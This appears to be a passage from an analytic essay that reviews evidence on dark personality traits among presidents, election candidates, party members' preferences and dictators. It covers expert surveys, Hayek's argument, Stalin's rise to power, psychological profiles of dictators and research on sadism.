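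Colder presidents don't seem to have been more successful either. Estimated coldheartedness was unrelated to nearly all the historians' ratings, and colder presidents were rated lower on pursuing equal justice and on ability to compromise. Greater presidents tended to be more concerned about the less fortunate, although biographers may have inferred this concern partly from the presidents' policies. They described recent Republican presidents, for instance, as unsympathetic towards the disadvantaged and recent Democratic presidents as tenderhearted but devious.

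The average score on impulsive antisociality also counts against a large difference in meanness, because that scale includes exploiting and blaming other people. But the scale also includes poor impulse control, and men who plan a presidential campaign for years may have unusually good self-control. That could lower their total score enough to hide a somewhat greater tendency to exploit others.

Presidents therefore stand out most clearly for narcissism, then for a willingness to deceive, and perhaps, allowing for their sex, for boldness. They may also be slightly more callous than other men, but these data can't show it. Experts rating the same president agree less about Factor 1 than about any other trait in the table, and the Factor 1 score does not distinguish a president who lies to get a bill through Congress from one who doesn't care whom the bill hurts.

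## Election candidates and elected politicians

The biographers' ratings cover only US presidents. Alessandro Nai, a political scientist at the University of Amsterdam, runs a survey in which experts rate candidates in dozens of countries, including many who lost. The experts rate leaders with autocratic tendencies as much darker than other candidates. But the survey compares politicians only with one another, and in self-reports, Danish politicians score higher on honesty and modesty than the public. It is still unclear whether elected politicians have darker personalities than other people.

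### A worldwide survey of experts

After each national election, Nai and his colleagues email scholars who study that country's politics and ask them to rate the leading candidates, usually two or three. They define expertise fairly loosely, so a relevant publication, a university chair, or a claim to expertise on a professional web page is enough. About one in five scholars reply.

Nai and Toros (2020), in *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, analysed ratings of 157 candidates in 81 elections between June 2016 and July 2019. More than 1,800 experts contributed, and an average of 6.3 rated each candidate. Just over three quarters of the experts worked in the country they were asked about. They leaned slightly to the left, averaging 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 10.

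The experts judge each dark trait on only two statements, adapted from the Dirty Dozen questionnaire, and the scores run from 0 to 4. One of the psychopathy statements is that the candidate tends to be callous or insensitive, so this score is closer to meanness than to boldness. In an earlier version of the data, candidates rated high on psychopathy also tended to be rated low on agreeableness (r = −.67) and emotional stability (r = −.57), whereas a bold person would be unusually calm.

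The experts did not separate the three traits very clearly. Their ratings of Machiavellianism correlated at .74 with those of both narcissism and psychopathy, so a candidate with a bad reputation tended to score high on all three.

Experts also disagree considerably about the same person. They agreed most about narcissism, but even there their ratings of a leader typically had a standard deviation of 0.75 points, slightly more than the spread between candidates. That implies a correlation of roughly .4 between two experts' ratings of the same candidate. Averaging the ratings of six experts raises the reliability to about .8.

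As a further check, Nai had students in Amsterdam rate Donald Trump, Angela Merkel and two Dutch politicians. The students' profiles closely matched the experts', with correlations between .76 and .97. This shows that the questions give consistent answers, but it also suggests that experts judge much the same public image as undergraduates who follow the news. If the experts had private knowledge of the candidates' characters, their ratings would probably have differed more from the students'.

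### Autocrats and populists

Nai and Toros picked out fourteen right-wing leaders whom political and media observers often describe as autocrats. The group includes Vladimir Putin, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Viktor Orbán and Trump, and also Narendra Modi, Benjamin Netanyahu and the Czech leader Andrej Babiš, some of whom other researchers might have left out. The experts rated these fourteen higher than the other 143 candidates on all three dark traits:

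| Trait | Autocrats | All other candidates | Other right-wing candidates | Gap with all others, in standard deviations | Gap with other right-wing candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 2.55 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 2.99 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.45 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Nai and Toros give smaller effect sizes than those in the table, between 0.51 and 0.67 for the comparison with all other candidates. They used a shortcut formula that assumes equal group sizes, which understates the gap when one group has 14 members and the other 143. The gaps in the table are calculated from their test statistics and the actual group sizes.

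These large differences shrink by about a third when the autocrats are compared with other right-wing candidates, which also removes some of the effect of the experts' own politics. Trump does not account for the differences either. The experts gave him the highest narcissism score of all 157 candidates, but without him the autocrats' average would fall only from 3.39 to 3.35. Emmanuel Macron, who is not one of the autocrats, also received a very high narcissism score, above 3.5.

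However, the way Nai and Toros chose the fourteen autocrats probably accounts for some of the gap. They did not ask the experts who was an autocrat, so the ratings and the classification are formally independent, but both are based on the same public conduct. If a president threatens to jail journalists, reporters will call him a strongman and political scientists will rate him as callous, whatever he is like in private.

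The fourteen had also all held high national office, while the comparison group includes many candidates who lost. Nai and Toros excluded far-right politicians who had not gained national power, such as Marine Le Pen and Geert Wilders. A leader in office has far more opportunities to treat people harshly than a defeated candidate. Comparing the fourteen only with other heads of government would remove this difference.

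Populists show a similar pattern. *The personality of populists* (Nai and Martínez i Coma, 2019) compared 33 populist candidates with 119 others from 73 elections. Experts rated the populists higher on narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and extraversion, and lower on agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability. These ratings may partly reflect how populists campaign, since they attack elites, often rudely.

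This does not independently confirm the result for autocrats, because both papers use the same survey and some leaders count as both populists and autocrats. The same is true of *Donald Trump, Populism, and the Age of Extremes* by Nai et al., which compares Trump with 21 other populists and 82 mainstream candidates, and of Nai and Jürgen Maier's later book *Dark Politics*. The survey covers only countries with competitive elections, so it leaves out dictators who took power by force.

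### The missing comparison with the public

KIJK, a Dutch popular-science magazine, wrote in 2026 that the autocrats Nai studied often have three traits also found in serious criminals. The survey cannot support that comparison, or show whether politicians have darker personalities than people in other occupations, because the experts rated only politicians.

Experts rated the average candidate about 2.8 out of 4 on narcissism, the highest average of the eight traits in the survey. It is unclear whether this is high for a prominent person, because nobody knows how experts would rate other prominent people. Nai and Toros surveyed 1,199 ordinary Americans about the same traits, but those people rated themselves, so politicians would probably look worse in a comparison even if they were no different.

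Researchers could fill this gap fairly easily by asking the same experts to rate well-known judges, scientists and broadcasters from each country on the same statements. This would not compare politicians with the general public, but it would show whether politicians stand out among people whom experts know from a distance.

### How politicians describe themselves

The best evidence from politicians' own answers comes from Denmark. For *House of Cards or West Wing?*, Schumacher and Zettler (2019) collected HEXACO personality questionnaires from 239 candidates for the national parliament, a group they describe as relatively representative. The candidates rated themselves much higher on Honesty-Humility than a community sample did. People who score high on this dimension describe themselves as sincere, fair, modest and uninterested in great wealth, while people with dark traits tend to score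 low. Taken at face value, the result means that Danish candidates have weaker dark traits than other Danes.

Within the group, women, more experienced politicians and more right-wing politicians reported higher Honesty-Humility. If parliament rewarded deceit, one would expect the opposite result for experience, because less honest politicians would last longer. But experienced politicians are also usually older and have had more practice at presenting themselves well, which could explain their higher scores.

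The experts in Nai's survey reported the opposite pattern for ideology. The figures in the table above imply that they gave right-wing candidates who were not autocrats an average of 2.55 on psychopathy, against about 1.87 for candidates of the left and centre. Denmark may be unusual, the experts may rate the right too harshly, or right-wing politicians may flatter themselves more. The two studies cannot show which of these explanations are right.

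The obvious objection to the whole Danish result is that the politicians may have flattered themselves. Ordinary people do this too, so the comparison is misleading only if politicians do it more. That seems likely, since presenting themselves as honest is part of their job, and a leaked answer could lose a candidate votes, while an ordinary person has little to lose. *Revealing their true colors?* describes a HEXACO survey of Danish politicians conducted during the 2015 general election. If this is the same survey, the candidates were describing themselves in the middle of a campaign.

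Politicians may appear more honest than the public only because they flatter themselves more when they answer questionnaires. For example, if they were 0.3 standard deviations less honest and humble than the public but inflated their answers by 0.8 standard deviations more than other people do, they would appear 0.5 standard deviations more honest and humble. Nobody has measured how much politicians inflate their answers.

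Even so, the Danish study's result is plausible, though surprising. Most candidates for a parliament are not famous or powerful, and many have little chance of winning a seat. Some presumably go into local party politics because they want better schools, and sit through years of meetings to get them. Such people might be somewhat more decent than average. But if that explains the result, we can infer little from the study about the few who go on to lead a government, because they have been through several more rounds of competition.

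Politicians' answers about other traits are easier to believe because experts rate them similarly. The Danish candidates described themselves as more extraverted than the public, and the experts in Nai's survey also rated candidates as rather extraverted. Nai and Toros mention similar results from an Italian study and a study of Danish members of parliament.

Politicians reply to researchers more readily in Denmark than elsewhere. Florczak, Ludeke and colleagues (2020), in *Do birds of a feather flock together?*, wrote to nearly all Danish municipal politicians, and 53 per cent answered. With a response rate that high, researchers could also ask politicians to nominate several party colleagues to describe them anonymously. Loyalties and grudges could bias the colleagues' descriptions, but comparing these with the politicians' own would give a first estimate of how much politicians flatter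 themselves.

### Who wants to run

Surveys of political ambition study people before they enter politics, when they have less of an image to protect. Peterson and Palmer (2019), in *The Dark Triad and nascent political ambition*, found that dark traits were related to political ambition. People high in Machiavellianism were more interested in holding office and more likely to enjoy some aspects of campaigning. In 2017, Julie Blais and Scott Pruysers also studied the dark triad as a source of political ambition.

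Liking for campaigning seems a useful clue to who runs for office. Many people like the idea of being a senator but would hate asking strangers for money and being friendly to rivals. If Machiavellians mind this less, they will be less likely to give up the idea before filing the papers.

According to Susquehanna University, Peterson acknowledges that the data come from students. The link may not hold for people who actually stand for office. Similarly, narcissism was associated with students' wish to start a business but did not distinguish entrepreneurs from employees.

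American students with dark traits are keener to run for office, yet Danish candidates report being more honest than average. These results would be compatible if candidates describe themselves too favourably, or if local party committees tend to pass over people they find manipulative. It would help to give a questionnaire to everyone who asks a party for a nomination, before the party chooses, and then compare those it selects with those it turns down.

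### Party members and voters

Most people say they want decent leaders. In 2020 Julian Aichholzer and Johanna Willmann found that citizens prefer politicians high in Honesty-Humility. To keep party loyalty from affecting the answers, other researchers invented a candidate. They showed each of 1,971 Americans one of eight descriptions of him, which emphasised different traits. People generally disliked the versions that emphasised dark traits.

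*Ripping the public apart* summarises earlier work, including *The dark side of the mood* (Nai et al., 2023), as showing that the public tends to dislike politicians with dark personalities but that more aggressive voters rather like them. Such a minority can be enough to win a nomination. If 30 per cent of a party's voters want the ruthless candidate and the rest divide evenly among four others, he wins, because each rival gets only 17.5 per cent.

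Research on Trump's supporters may reflect the same attraction. Neumann and Ngo (2025), in *Malevolent vs. benevolent dispositions and conservative political ideology in the Trump era*, analysed a sample of 1,000 American men and another of 8,047 men and women. Those who reported more psychopathic and other malevolent traits, and less empathy, tended to have more conservative views. The measure of conservatism combined opinions of Trump with views on social and economic issues, so the link does not show that callous people are drawn to Trump's personality. They may simply agree with his policies. The link is also only a tendency, and many conservatives will score low on these malevolent traits.

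Party members in some countries have unusual power over who leads, so what they want in a leader can matter as much as what voters want. In 2019 and 2022, members of Britain's Conservative Party chose a new leader who became prime minister without a general election.

*Are the members of populist radical right parties more likely to value ‘dark triad’ leaders?* is a study of Britain by the political scientists Tim Bale and Paul Webb. PoliticsHome reported in September 2026 that their research found members of right-wing parties fairly well disposed towards narcissistic and Machiavellian leaders. ConservativeHome, a website for Conservative activists, describes a survey of voters and party members just after the July 2024 general election. Members of the Conservatives and Reform UK differed from members of Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens on most of its questions about dark traits.

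Bale warns Conservative members that voters are much less fond of leaders with dark traits than they are. He reports that the members who most admired these traits tended to favour Kemi Badenoch for the leadership over James Cleverly or Tom Tugendhat, with Robert Jenrick somewhere in between. This finding describes what those members hoped for in a leader and does not rate the personalities of the four candidates.

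The timing may have affected the answers. In July 2024 the Conservatives had just suffered one of the worst defeats in their history, and members of a beaten party may want a combative leader more than they otherwise would. Repeating the questions after a Conservative victory or a Labour defeat would show how much of the difference between the parties persists. People may also accept manipulation in a leader without admiring it, if they think it wins elections.

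### Do dark candidates win more votes?

In *The Electoral Success of Angels and Demons*, Nai (2019) used an earlier version of his expert survey, covering 122 candidates from 55 elections, to compare each candidate's share of the vote with their ratings on all eight traits. He controlled for incumbency, age, sex, ideology, campaign style and the electoral system.

Narcissism and Machiavellianism made no clear difference to the vote. Each extra point in a candidate's psychopathy rating, on a scale of 0 to 4, went with about 4.2 more percentage points of the vote, but the margin of error runs from −0.6 to 8.9, so the true effect could be zero. The link was also weaker when Nai measured success in other ways or accounted for each country's region and economy. Conscientiousness had a larger and more certain effect, of 5.7 percentage points.

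The psychopathy result is hard to interpret even if it is real. Nai expected psychopathy to help candidates because bold people stay calm under pressure, but his scale measures callousness, and experts saw the candidates who scored high on it as emotionally unstable. The experts, like the presidents' biographers, knew who had won when they gave their ratings, which may have made winners seem more ruthless.

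The estimate may also be too low, because Nai held constant how much each candidate's campaign used fear. Vote share was about 3.9 percentage points higher for each extra point on an 11-point scale of fear use. If candidates high in psychopathy win votes partly by frightening people, his estimate leaves out that advantage.

Narcissism seemed to help candidates on the right and hurt those on the left. For a candidate one standard deviation to the right of the average, each extra point of narcissism went with about 4.5 more percentage points of the vote. For one equally far to the left, it went with about 7.5 fewer. This would fit the preferences of British party members. But Nai tested 32 such combinations, including this one, and four were statistically significant, when one or two would be expected by chance.

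In *Nice guys finish last*, Joly, Soroka and Loewen (2018) had members of four Belgian parliaments rate their own personalities on a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. Less agreeable politicians tended to be more successful. Nai, however, found no effect of agreeableness on votes. The Belgian study covered later career stages as well as elections, and disagreeable politicians may do better when competing for party and government posts than with voters. Because all its participants had already won a seat, the study cannot show whether disagreeable candidates are more likely to be elected in the first place.

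General elections would select only weakly for psychopathy even if Nai's estimate were exactly right. The estimate is equivalent to a correlation of about .22 with vote share, and voters usually choose between only two or three serious candidates. In a three-way race, the selection model implies that the winner would on average be less than a fifth of a standard deviation more callous than the average of the three. If heads of government are much more callous than the public, most of the difference must arise before the campaign, when people decide to enter politics and parties choose candidates, or after the winner takes office.

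## Dictators and violent competition for power

Unlike the losers of a democratic election, the losers of a struggle for power in a dictatorship may be imprisoned or executed. Elections seem to favour callous candidates only slightly, if at all, but one would expect violent contests to favour them much more. A few dictators almost certainly had extremely dark personalities, but nobody knows how common this is, because psychologists have mostly profiled notorious dictators.

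### Hayek's argument

The best-known argument that dictatorship selects for bad character is in "Why the Worst Get on Top", a chapter of the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). Hayek was answering people who thought that the Nazi state was cruel only because thugs happened to run it, and that decent people could run a similar state well.

Hayek first considers who would join a movement large enough to impose one plan on a whole society. He thinks that educated people disagree too much to form such a group, that gullible people will adopt any creed they hear often enough, and that people unite more easily around hatred of an enemy than around a positive aim. These claims are about followers, so little can be inferred from them about the leader, who could be a cynic or a sincere fanatic.

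Hayek argues that a totalitarian state puts one goal above everything else, so it needs officials who will shoot hostages, spy and deceive. People with ordinary morals avoid these jobs, so being willing to do them helps officials get promoted, and the highest positions go to people who rose this way. Hayek cites the economist Frank Knight, who thought a tenderhearted person was about as likely to hold power in such a state as to become "whipping-master in a slave plantation".

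The argument depends heavily on how many ordinary people refuse to take part in atrocities. Suppose that 1 per cent of officials have extremely dark traits, and that nine in ten of them would agree to run a prison camp, compared with one in ten of the other officials. About 8 per cent of camp commandants would then have extremely dark traits. If the next promotion required another atrocity and the same proportions agreed, the share would rise to 45 per cent. But if half of the other officials agreed each time, because they believed in the cause or feared the consequences of refusing, the share would be about 2 per cent after the first promotion and 3 per cent after the second.

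Hayek compares the moral fervour behind Nazism and communism to that of the great religions, which is a reason to expect many people to agree to commit atrocities for these causes. He says that this fervour cannot excuse the people who guide policy, because a dictator's assistants must have no convictions of their own. However, a sincere fanatic can be as willing as a cynic to shoot hostages.

There is a little evidence on the men Hayek had in mind. *Understanding Madmen* (Coolidge, Davis and Segal, 2007) describes research on the inkblot tests of 21 Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg, which found no pathological trait they all shared. The leaders differed from rank-and-file German personnel and Danish collaborators in education, occupation and class, but not in mental disturbance. This counts only slightly against Hayek, because inkblot tests are a crude measure of callousness, and two of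 the worst men he names, Himmler and Heydrich, died before the trial.

The last step of the argument does not fit every dictator. Saddam Hussein helped build Iraq's security services before he became president, but Hitler led his party from early on and never had to earn promotion in a secret police force. Hayek also limits his claim to totalitarian states, and he concedes that a fascist regime that took power without violence might have a better type of leader. A king or general with no plan to remake society has fewer atrocities to assign as tests of his subordinates.

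### Loyalty, purges and coups

Political economists usually explain dictators' behaviour by their incentives. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that every ruler must satisfy a "winning coalition", the people whose support keeps him in office. A democratic leader needs millions of voters and can please that many only with good policies. A dictator may need just a few hundred officers and party bosses, so he can buy their support with money and privileges and neglect everyone else.

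Bueno de Mesquita's favourite example is Leopold II, who was a constitutional monarch in Belgium and at the same time the absolute ruler of the Congo. He presided over social reforms in Belgium, while his agents in the Congo took hostages and mutilated people to extract rubber. The same man can therefore behave very differently under two political systems. His personality may still have mattered, since he may have been a callous man whom the Belgian parliament restrained.

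Incentives can explain rulers' personalities only if some people are less willing than others to do what the system rewards, and those people lose. For example, a ruler may suspect that an old friend in the army is planning a coup. If he waits and the suspicion is correct, he may be dead within a week. Rulers who cannot bring themselves to arrest a friend will on average have shorter careers, provided that such suspicions are often correct and that the arrests don't frighten other allies into plotting against them.

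Purges also affect who is left to take over. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2011) models why dictators surround themselves with mediocre people. An able adviser can judge which of the ruler's enemies is strong enough to win, so he knows when he would gain from treason. A ruler in a weak position is therefore safer with a less perceptive adviser. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two economists called this a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but not for precise forecasts.

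*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) models a dictator whose chance of survival depends on how loyal subordinates choose to be. Competent subordinates can expect to find work under the next ruler, so they have less reason to protect the current one. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach and two colleagues are working on a model in which the dictator's right-hand man can also try to seize power.

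These models are about competence and loyalty, and they suggest a different kind of successor from Hayek's. If dictators choose deputies who seem loyal and harmless, the next dictator will often be one of those deputies. This favours dull people and patient deceivers over the openly ruthless.

### Limits on the advantage of ruthlessness

A dictator also needs allies, and they can turn on him. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that regime insiders removed 205 of 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. A ruler who kills his allies gives the survivors a reason to act together. In another model by Egorov and Sonin, a ruler who executes his defeated rivals gains some quiet years, but whoever defeats him later has more reason to execute him too.

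If a conspirator boasts when drunk or loses his temper with an informer, the secret police will probably catch and kill him before he can take power. Dictatorships are therefore likely to select strongly against the impulsive part of psychopathy, but not against the callous part.

Many autocrats inherit power, so their rise depends less on ruthlessness. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) lists five rulers of fairly autocratic regimes who seemed more benevolent than Hitler, Stalin or Mao: Juan Carlos I of Spain, Kemal Atatürk, Mikhail Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius. Only Atatürk won power through war. Franco chose Juan Carlos as his successor, Marcus Aurelius was an emperor's adopted son, and a party committee picked Gorbachev. But five hand-picked examples cannot show that peaceful routes to power produce better rulers, and inheritance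 also gave Rome Marcus Aurelius's son Commodus, who let his soldiers plunder the population.

Inheritance does not always remove competition either. Kim Jong-il had to outmanoeuvre an uncle, and his father had other sons.

### How Stalin beat his rivals

Stalin's rise in the 1920s shows which traits can help in a contest for power. In April 1922 he became general secretary of the Communist Party, which gave him great influence over appointments. His better-known colleagues preferred speeches and theory to personnel work. Over the next few years Stalin filled provincial posts with people who owed him their jobs and who later voted at party congresses. This took diligence and patience, which are not dark traits, but also a calculating interest in who was indebted to him.

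The most dangerous moment for Stalin came after Lenin died in January 1924. Lenin had left a letter calling Stalin too rude and urging the party to remove him from his post. When senior party members heard the letter that May, his rivals made ordinary political mistakes. Grigori Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, both ambitious, spoke up for Stalin because they wanted his help against Leon Trotsky, whom they feared more. Trotsky, who was proud, said nothing to avoid an awkward argument.

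Stalin then made himself look moderate. When Zinoviev and his supporters demanded Trotsky's expulsion from the party, Stalin opposed it and warned that expelling one comrade would lead to expelling others. A more impulsive man might have taken the chance to get rid of Trotsky. At the end of 1925 Stalin joined Nikolai Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev, who lost the vote at the party congress by 559 to 65. They allied with Trotsky only in 1926, and Stalin had all three expelled the next year.

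Stalin turned against Bukharin in 1928, when he adopted much of the rapid industrialisation that the defeated opposition had wanted. Bukharin went secretly to Kamenev and described Stalin as an unprincipled intriguer who would change his theories to get rid of someone. The description was accurate, but Bukharin had already helped to defeat the people who might have protected him. He lost his seat in the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, in November 1929.

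The traits that helped Stalin most were manipulation, self-control and a readiness to betray allies, which fit Machiavellianism better than classic psychopathy. He defeated Zinoviev, Kamenev and Bukharin without killing them, and had them shot between 1936 and 1938, long after they had lost. If he enjoyed cruelty, it probably helped him little in the 1920s, and showing it openly might have united his rivals against him sooner.

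Stalin's rise is only one case, and personality may not have decided it. Any patient person who controlled appointments would have had a large advantage, and his promise to build socialism in one country appealed to tired party members. His rivals were not gentle either, since they had all supported the terror of the civil war. Much of what we know about his intrigues comes from people he defeated, who had reason to blame his cunning rather than their own mistakes.

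### Psychological profiles of dictators

Frederick Coolidge and his colleagues have made the most systematic attempt to measure dictators' personalities. They ask informants to complete a questionnaire of 225 statements about the dictator, which covers 14 personality disorders as well as some other conditions. The results are T-scores, with an average of 50. Coolidge and Segal (2009), in *Is Kim Jong-il like Saddam Hussein and Adolf Hitler?*, compare three dictators, and the same six scales came out highest for all of them:

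| Scale | Hitler | Saddam Hussein | Kim Jong-il |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informants | 5 historians | 11 Iraqis who had known him | 1 psychiatrist |
| Sadistic | 75.9 | 81.0 | 81.1 |
| Paranoid | 78.4 | 79.3 | 77.8 |
| Antisocial | 77.8 | 77.4 | 74.1 |
| Narcissistic | 76.9 | 74.2 | 76.0 |
| Schizoid (cold and solitary) | 67.4 | 72.6 | 75.0 |
| Schizotypal (odd in thought and manner) | 67.2 | 70.7 | 74.2 |

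For the Hitler study, Coolidge and colleagues wrote to 19 scholars and got five completed questionnaires. One who declined felt that he was guessing too much. The five agreed fairly well across all 38 scales (a median correlation of .72), but less well on the 14 personality disorders (.55). Their paranoia scores for Hitler ranged from 68 to 90. The researchers asked about Hitler as he was before he became chancellor in 1933, but they doubt that anyone could keep his later behaviour out of that judgement. They also suggest asking Nazi sympathisers, since agreement between admirers and opponents would be more convincing.

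Saddam's informants had known him for a median of 24 years, which makes them better witnesses than most people who rate leaders, and their average agreement was .57. But they were all former Iraqi nationals, and some presumably had reason to hate him. They rated him well above average on all 14 disorders, including dependent personality disorder, a submissive need to be taken care of. He scored 67.5 on that scale, which is hard to believe of a man who ruled Iraq for 24 years. The informants' general condemnation of him probably influenced all their answers.

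Kim's profile has the weakest support, because it comes from one anonymous South Korean psychiatrist who had published on North Korean politics. Coolidge and Segal acknowledge that they cannot tell how biased he was, and that questions tested on Americans may not suit a North Korean. The rank order of Kim's 14 scores correlated at .76 with both Hitler's and Saddam's. These correlations are limited evidence that the three men had similar personalities, because people may attribute the same villainous traits to any ruler they hate. Nobody has given the questionnaire to informants on a benign autocrat to see whether his profile looks different.

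Other profilers rely on a single expert's reading of the evidence. The psychiatrist Jerrold Post wrote profiles for the CIA, including those of Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat that Jimmy Carter used at the Camp David peace talks. According to *Leadership Analysis and Political Psychology in the 21st Century*, Post left the agency in 1986 and later profiled Saddam, Kim, Muammar Gaddafi and Fidel Castro, among others. *The Personality Profile of North Korea's Kim Jong-Il* (Immelman, 2003) likewise based its profile on media reports, using the same inventory as the profile of Obama described earlier.

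These profiles are meant to help negotiators predict what one person will do, and sometimes they succeed. Walter Langer and Henry Murray each profiled Hitler in 1943, and both predicted his suicide. But experts can reach very different conclusions about the same leader. Post told Congress in 1990 that Saddam showed no sign of psychosis and was patient rather than impulsive, while Coolidge and Segal's informants rated him four standard deviations above average on psychotic thinking.

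Post and several others see dictators as malignant narcissists, a term popularized by the psychoanalyst Otto Kernberg. In *Malignant Leadership*, Immelman (2001) lists the components of malignant narcissism as pathological narcissism, antisocial features, paranoid traits and unconstrained aggression. In *Why Tyrants Go Too Far*, the political scientist Betty Glad (2002) applied the idea to several ancient tyrants and to Stalin, Hitler and Saddam. She argues that such a person has some advantages in rising to power but loses touch with reality once his position is secure.

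Glad's choice of cases makes her finding partly circular. She defined a tyrant as someone who rules without law, pursues his own advantage and uses extreme cruelty, according to extracts from her paper quoted in *Part 2; Narcissism and Deliberate Withholding*, a personal blog post by Talentcel and Narcissism Research. Anyone who fits this definition will look selfish, antisocial and aggressive. Her cases can illustrate how malignant narcissism might work in a ruler, but they cannot show how many autocrats have it.

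### The dictators nobody profiles

The same problem affects all the profiles, because researchers chose these men for the harm they did. Suppose that 20 of 200 autocrats are malevolent, and that half of those 20 and 5 per cent of the other 180 commit atrocities that make them notorious. Ten of the 19 notorious autocrats would then be malevolent. A psychologist who profiled only those 19 would conclude that most autocrats are malevolent, although the true share is one in ten.

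Hindsight would raise the estimate further. Althaus and Baumann support their claim that malevolent people often rise to power with a list that includes Mussolini, Pol Pot and Nicolae Ceaușescu. They admit that historians may notice dark traits more readily in leaders who caused great harm, and that a more rigorous analysis is needed. The list shows that malevolent people can become dictators, which is worrying in itself, but it does not show how often this happens.

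To estimate how common dark traits are among dictators, researchers would have to sample at random from all autocrats who met a fixed rule, such as having governed a country of more than a million people for at least a year since 1945. As with the presidents, raters should see only evidence from before each man took power, with the names removed. They would still recognise Stalin, but few would recognise Sangoulé Lamizana, who ruled Upper Volta from 1966 to 1980. The sample should also include people who lost the same contests for power.

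The researchers should also record how each autocrat came to power, because coups, civil wars, party committees and royal families may select for different traits. If they rated 100 autocrats and found that ten were malevolent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 18 per cent. They would need about 200 coup leaders and 200 heirs to distinguish a rate of 20 per cent in the first group from 10 per cent in the second, and there have probably been fewer than 200 heirs since 1945.

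Poor records would be another obstacle, since dictators often rewrite the history of their early careers, as Stalin did. Eastern Europe may be the best place to begin, because the archives that opened there after 1989 cover both communist leaders and many of the colleagues they defeated.

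## Sadism among rulers and those who carry out state violence

Stalin had Zinoviev, Kamenev and Bukharin shot years after he had defeated them. He may have enjoyed it, but he may also have feared that they would regain power, or wanted to frighten everyone else. The motives for most state violence are similarly uncertain. Historians can show that a ruler ordered torture much more easily than they can show that he enjoyed it, and torturers usually had other reasons too. Sadists are probably a minority at every level of command, though nobody has measured their share.

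### Pleasure and other motives

A colonel who orders his men to torture a prisoner is a sadist only if the suffering itself gives him pleasure. He may give the order because he wants the names of the prisoner's friends, believes that the prisoner's party threatens the nation, or fears for his position if he refuses. Any of these motives is enough to explain the order.

A colonel's behaviour can reveal sadism only where a sadist would act differently from other people. If he hurts prisoners only to get names, he should stop once he has them. A sadist would be inclined to continue, to visit the cells when nobody needs him there, and to accept losses as a result, such as the loss of a useful informant. His private conduct is especially informative, because public cruelty may be meant to intimidate.

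Laughing while hurting someone is weaker evidence of sadism than it seems. In 1963 Stanley Milgram described an experiment in which he told 40 men to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. Fourteen laughed nervously, and several were plainly distressed.

The SS distinguished between these motives. In October 1942 Himmler ruled that men who killed Jews without orders should normally go unpunished if their motives were political, but should face a court if their motives were selfish, sadistic or sexual. The next year an SS court sentenced the officer Max Täubner to ten years in prison for unauthorised massacres in Ukraine. The judges objected to his cruelty and to the photographs he had taken, but not to the killing of Jews. Such trials were rare, and Himmler cared mainly about discipline, but even a murderous organisation may regard open sadists as a problem.

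### Sadism in the laboratory

Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus published the best-known experiments on everyday sadism in 2013. In the first, 71 people chose between killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets and putting a hand in ice water. About a quarter chose to kill the bugs, which they dropped into what looked like a working coffee grinder. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* explains that the machine was rigged and no bugs were hurt. People who scored higher on sadism were more likely to choose killing, and those who did reported more pleasure.

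In the second experiment, people could blast an innocent opponent with loud noise. When this took no effort, people with any of several dark traits gave louder blasts. When they first had to do a tedious task to earn the chance, only the sadists tended to do it. This is better evidence of enjoyment, because people who are indifferent to suffering have no reason to work for the chance to cause it. *The Moderating Effects of “Dark” Personality Traits and Message Vividness* cites both results as evidence that a milder form of sadism exists in people without a clinical disorder.

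Questionnaires are worse at identifying enjoyment of harm than willingness to cause it. *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy* describes a 2025 study in which people read short stories about someone causing emotional harm. Scores on an everyday-sadism scale correlated at .37 with readers' willingness to do something similar, but at only .13 with how good the stories made them feel. The scale may therefore partly measure readiness to hurt people for reasons other than enjoyment.

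The experiments also differ from a ruler's situation. A student who kills a bug stands next to it, while a ruler may sign a list of names and never see the victims. *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* reports experiments in which people operated a machine that seemed to crush ladybirds. Those who were further away minded it less. If the same is true of human victims, an ordinary person will find it easier to order a killing than to carry one out. A sadist presumably gets less pleasure from suffering he cannot see. Signing an order in an office is therefore poor evidence of sadism, even if the order kills many people.

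People's attitude to the victim also matters. *Sadism and Personality Disorders* describes a study in which people who saw themselves as more similar to bugs killed fewer of them. A ruler who regards his enemies as vermin may be kind to everyone else, so his treatment of those enemies is weak evidence of a general taste for cruelty.

Informants gave Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-il very high scores for sadism, but those scores do not show that either man enjoyed cruelty. The questionnaire that Coolidge and Segal used takes sadistic personality disorder from the appendix of the 1987 American psychiatric manual. *Sadistic Personality Disorder and Comorbid Mental Illness in Adolescent Psychiatric Inpatients* (Myers, Burket and Husted, 2006) calls the diagnosis controversial, and the manual's next edition left it out. The diagnosis required four of eight signs, and only one of them was being amused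 by suffering or taking pleasure in it. Others included using violence to dominate people, humiliating them in front of others and getting one's way through fear, so almost any feared dictator could qualify without enjoying cruelty.

### Stalin, Hitler and Saddam Hussein

The archives contain many of Stalin's own notes on torture, and most have an obvious purpose. In 1937, for example, he wrote that interrogators should beat Iosif Unshlikht, an arrested official, for failing to name Polish agents. He wanted information, or at least confessions that would justify more arrests.

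A better sign of enjoyment is a drawing that circulated among Soviet leaders in 1930, which shows the finance commissar, Nikolai Bryukhanov, hanging by his genitals. Stalin added a note saying that Bryukhanov should hang like this for his sins, and that if he held up, they should consider him acquitted. Stalin clearly found the idea of a colleague in agony funny. But this was a crude joke shared among powerful men, and Bryukhanov only lost his post that year, though Stalin's police shot him in 1938.

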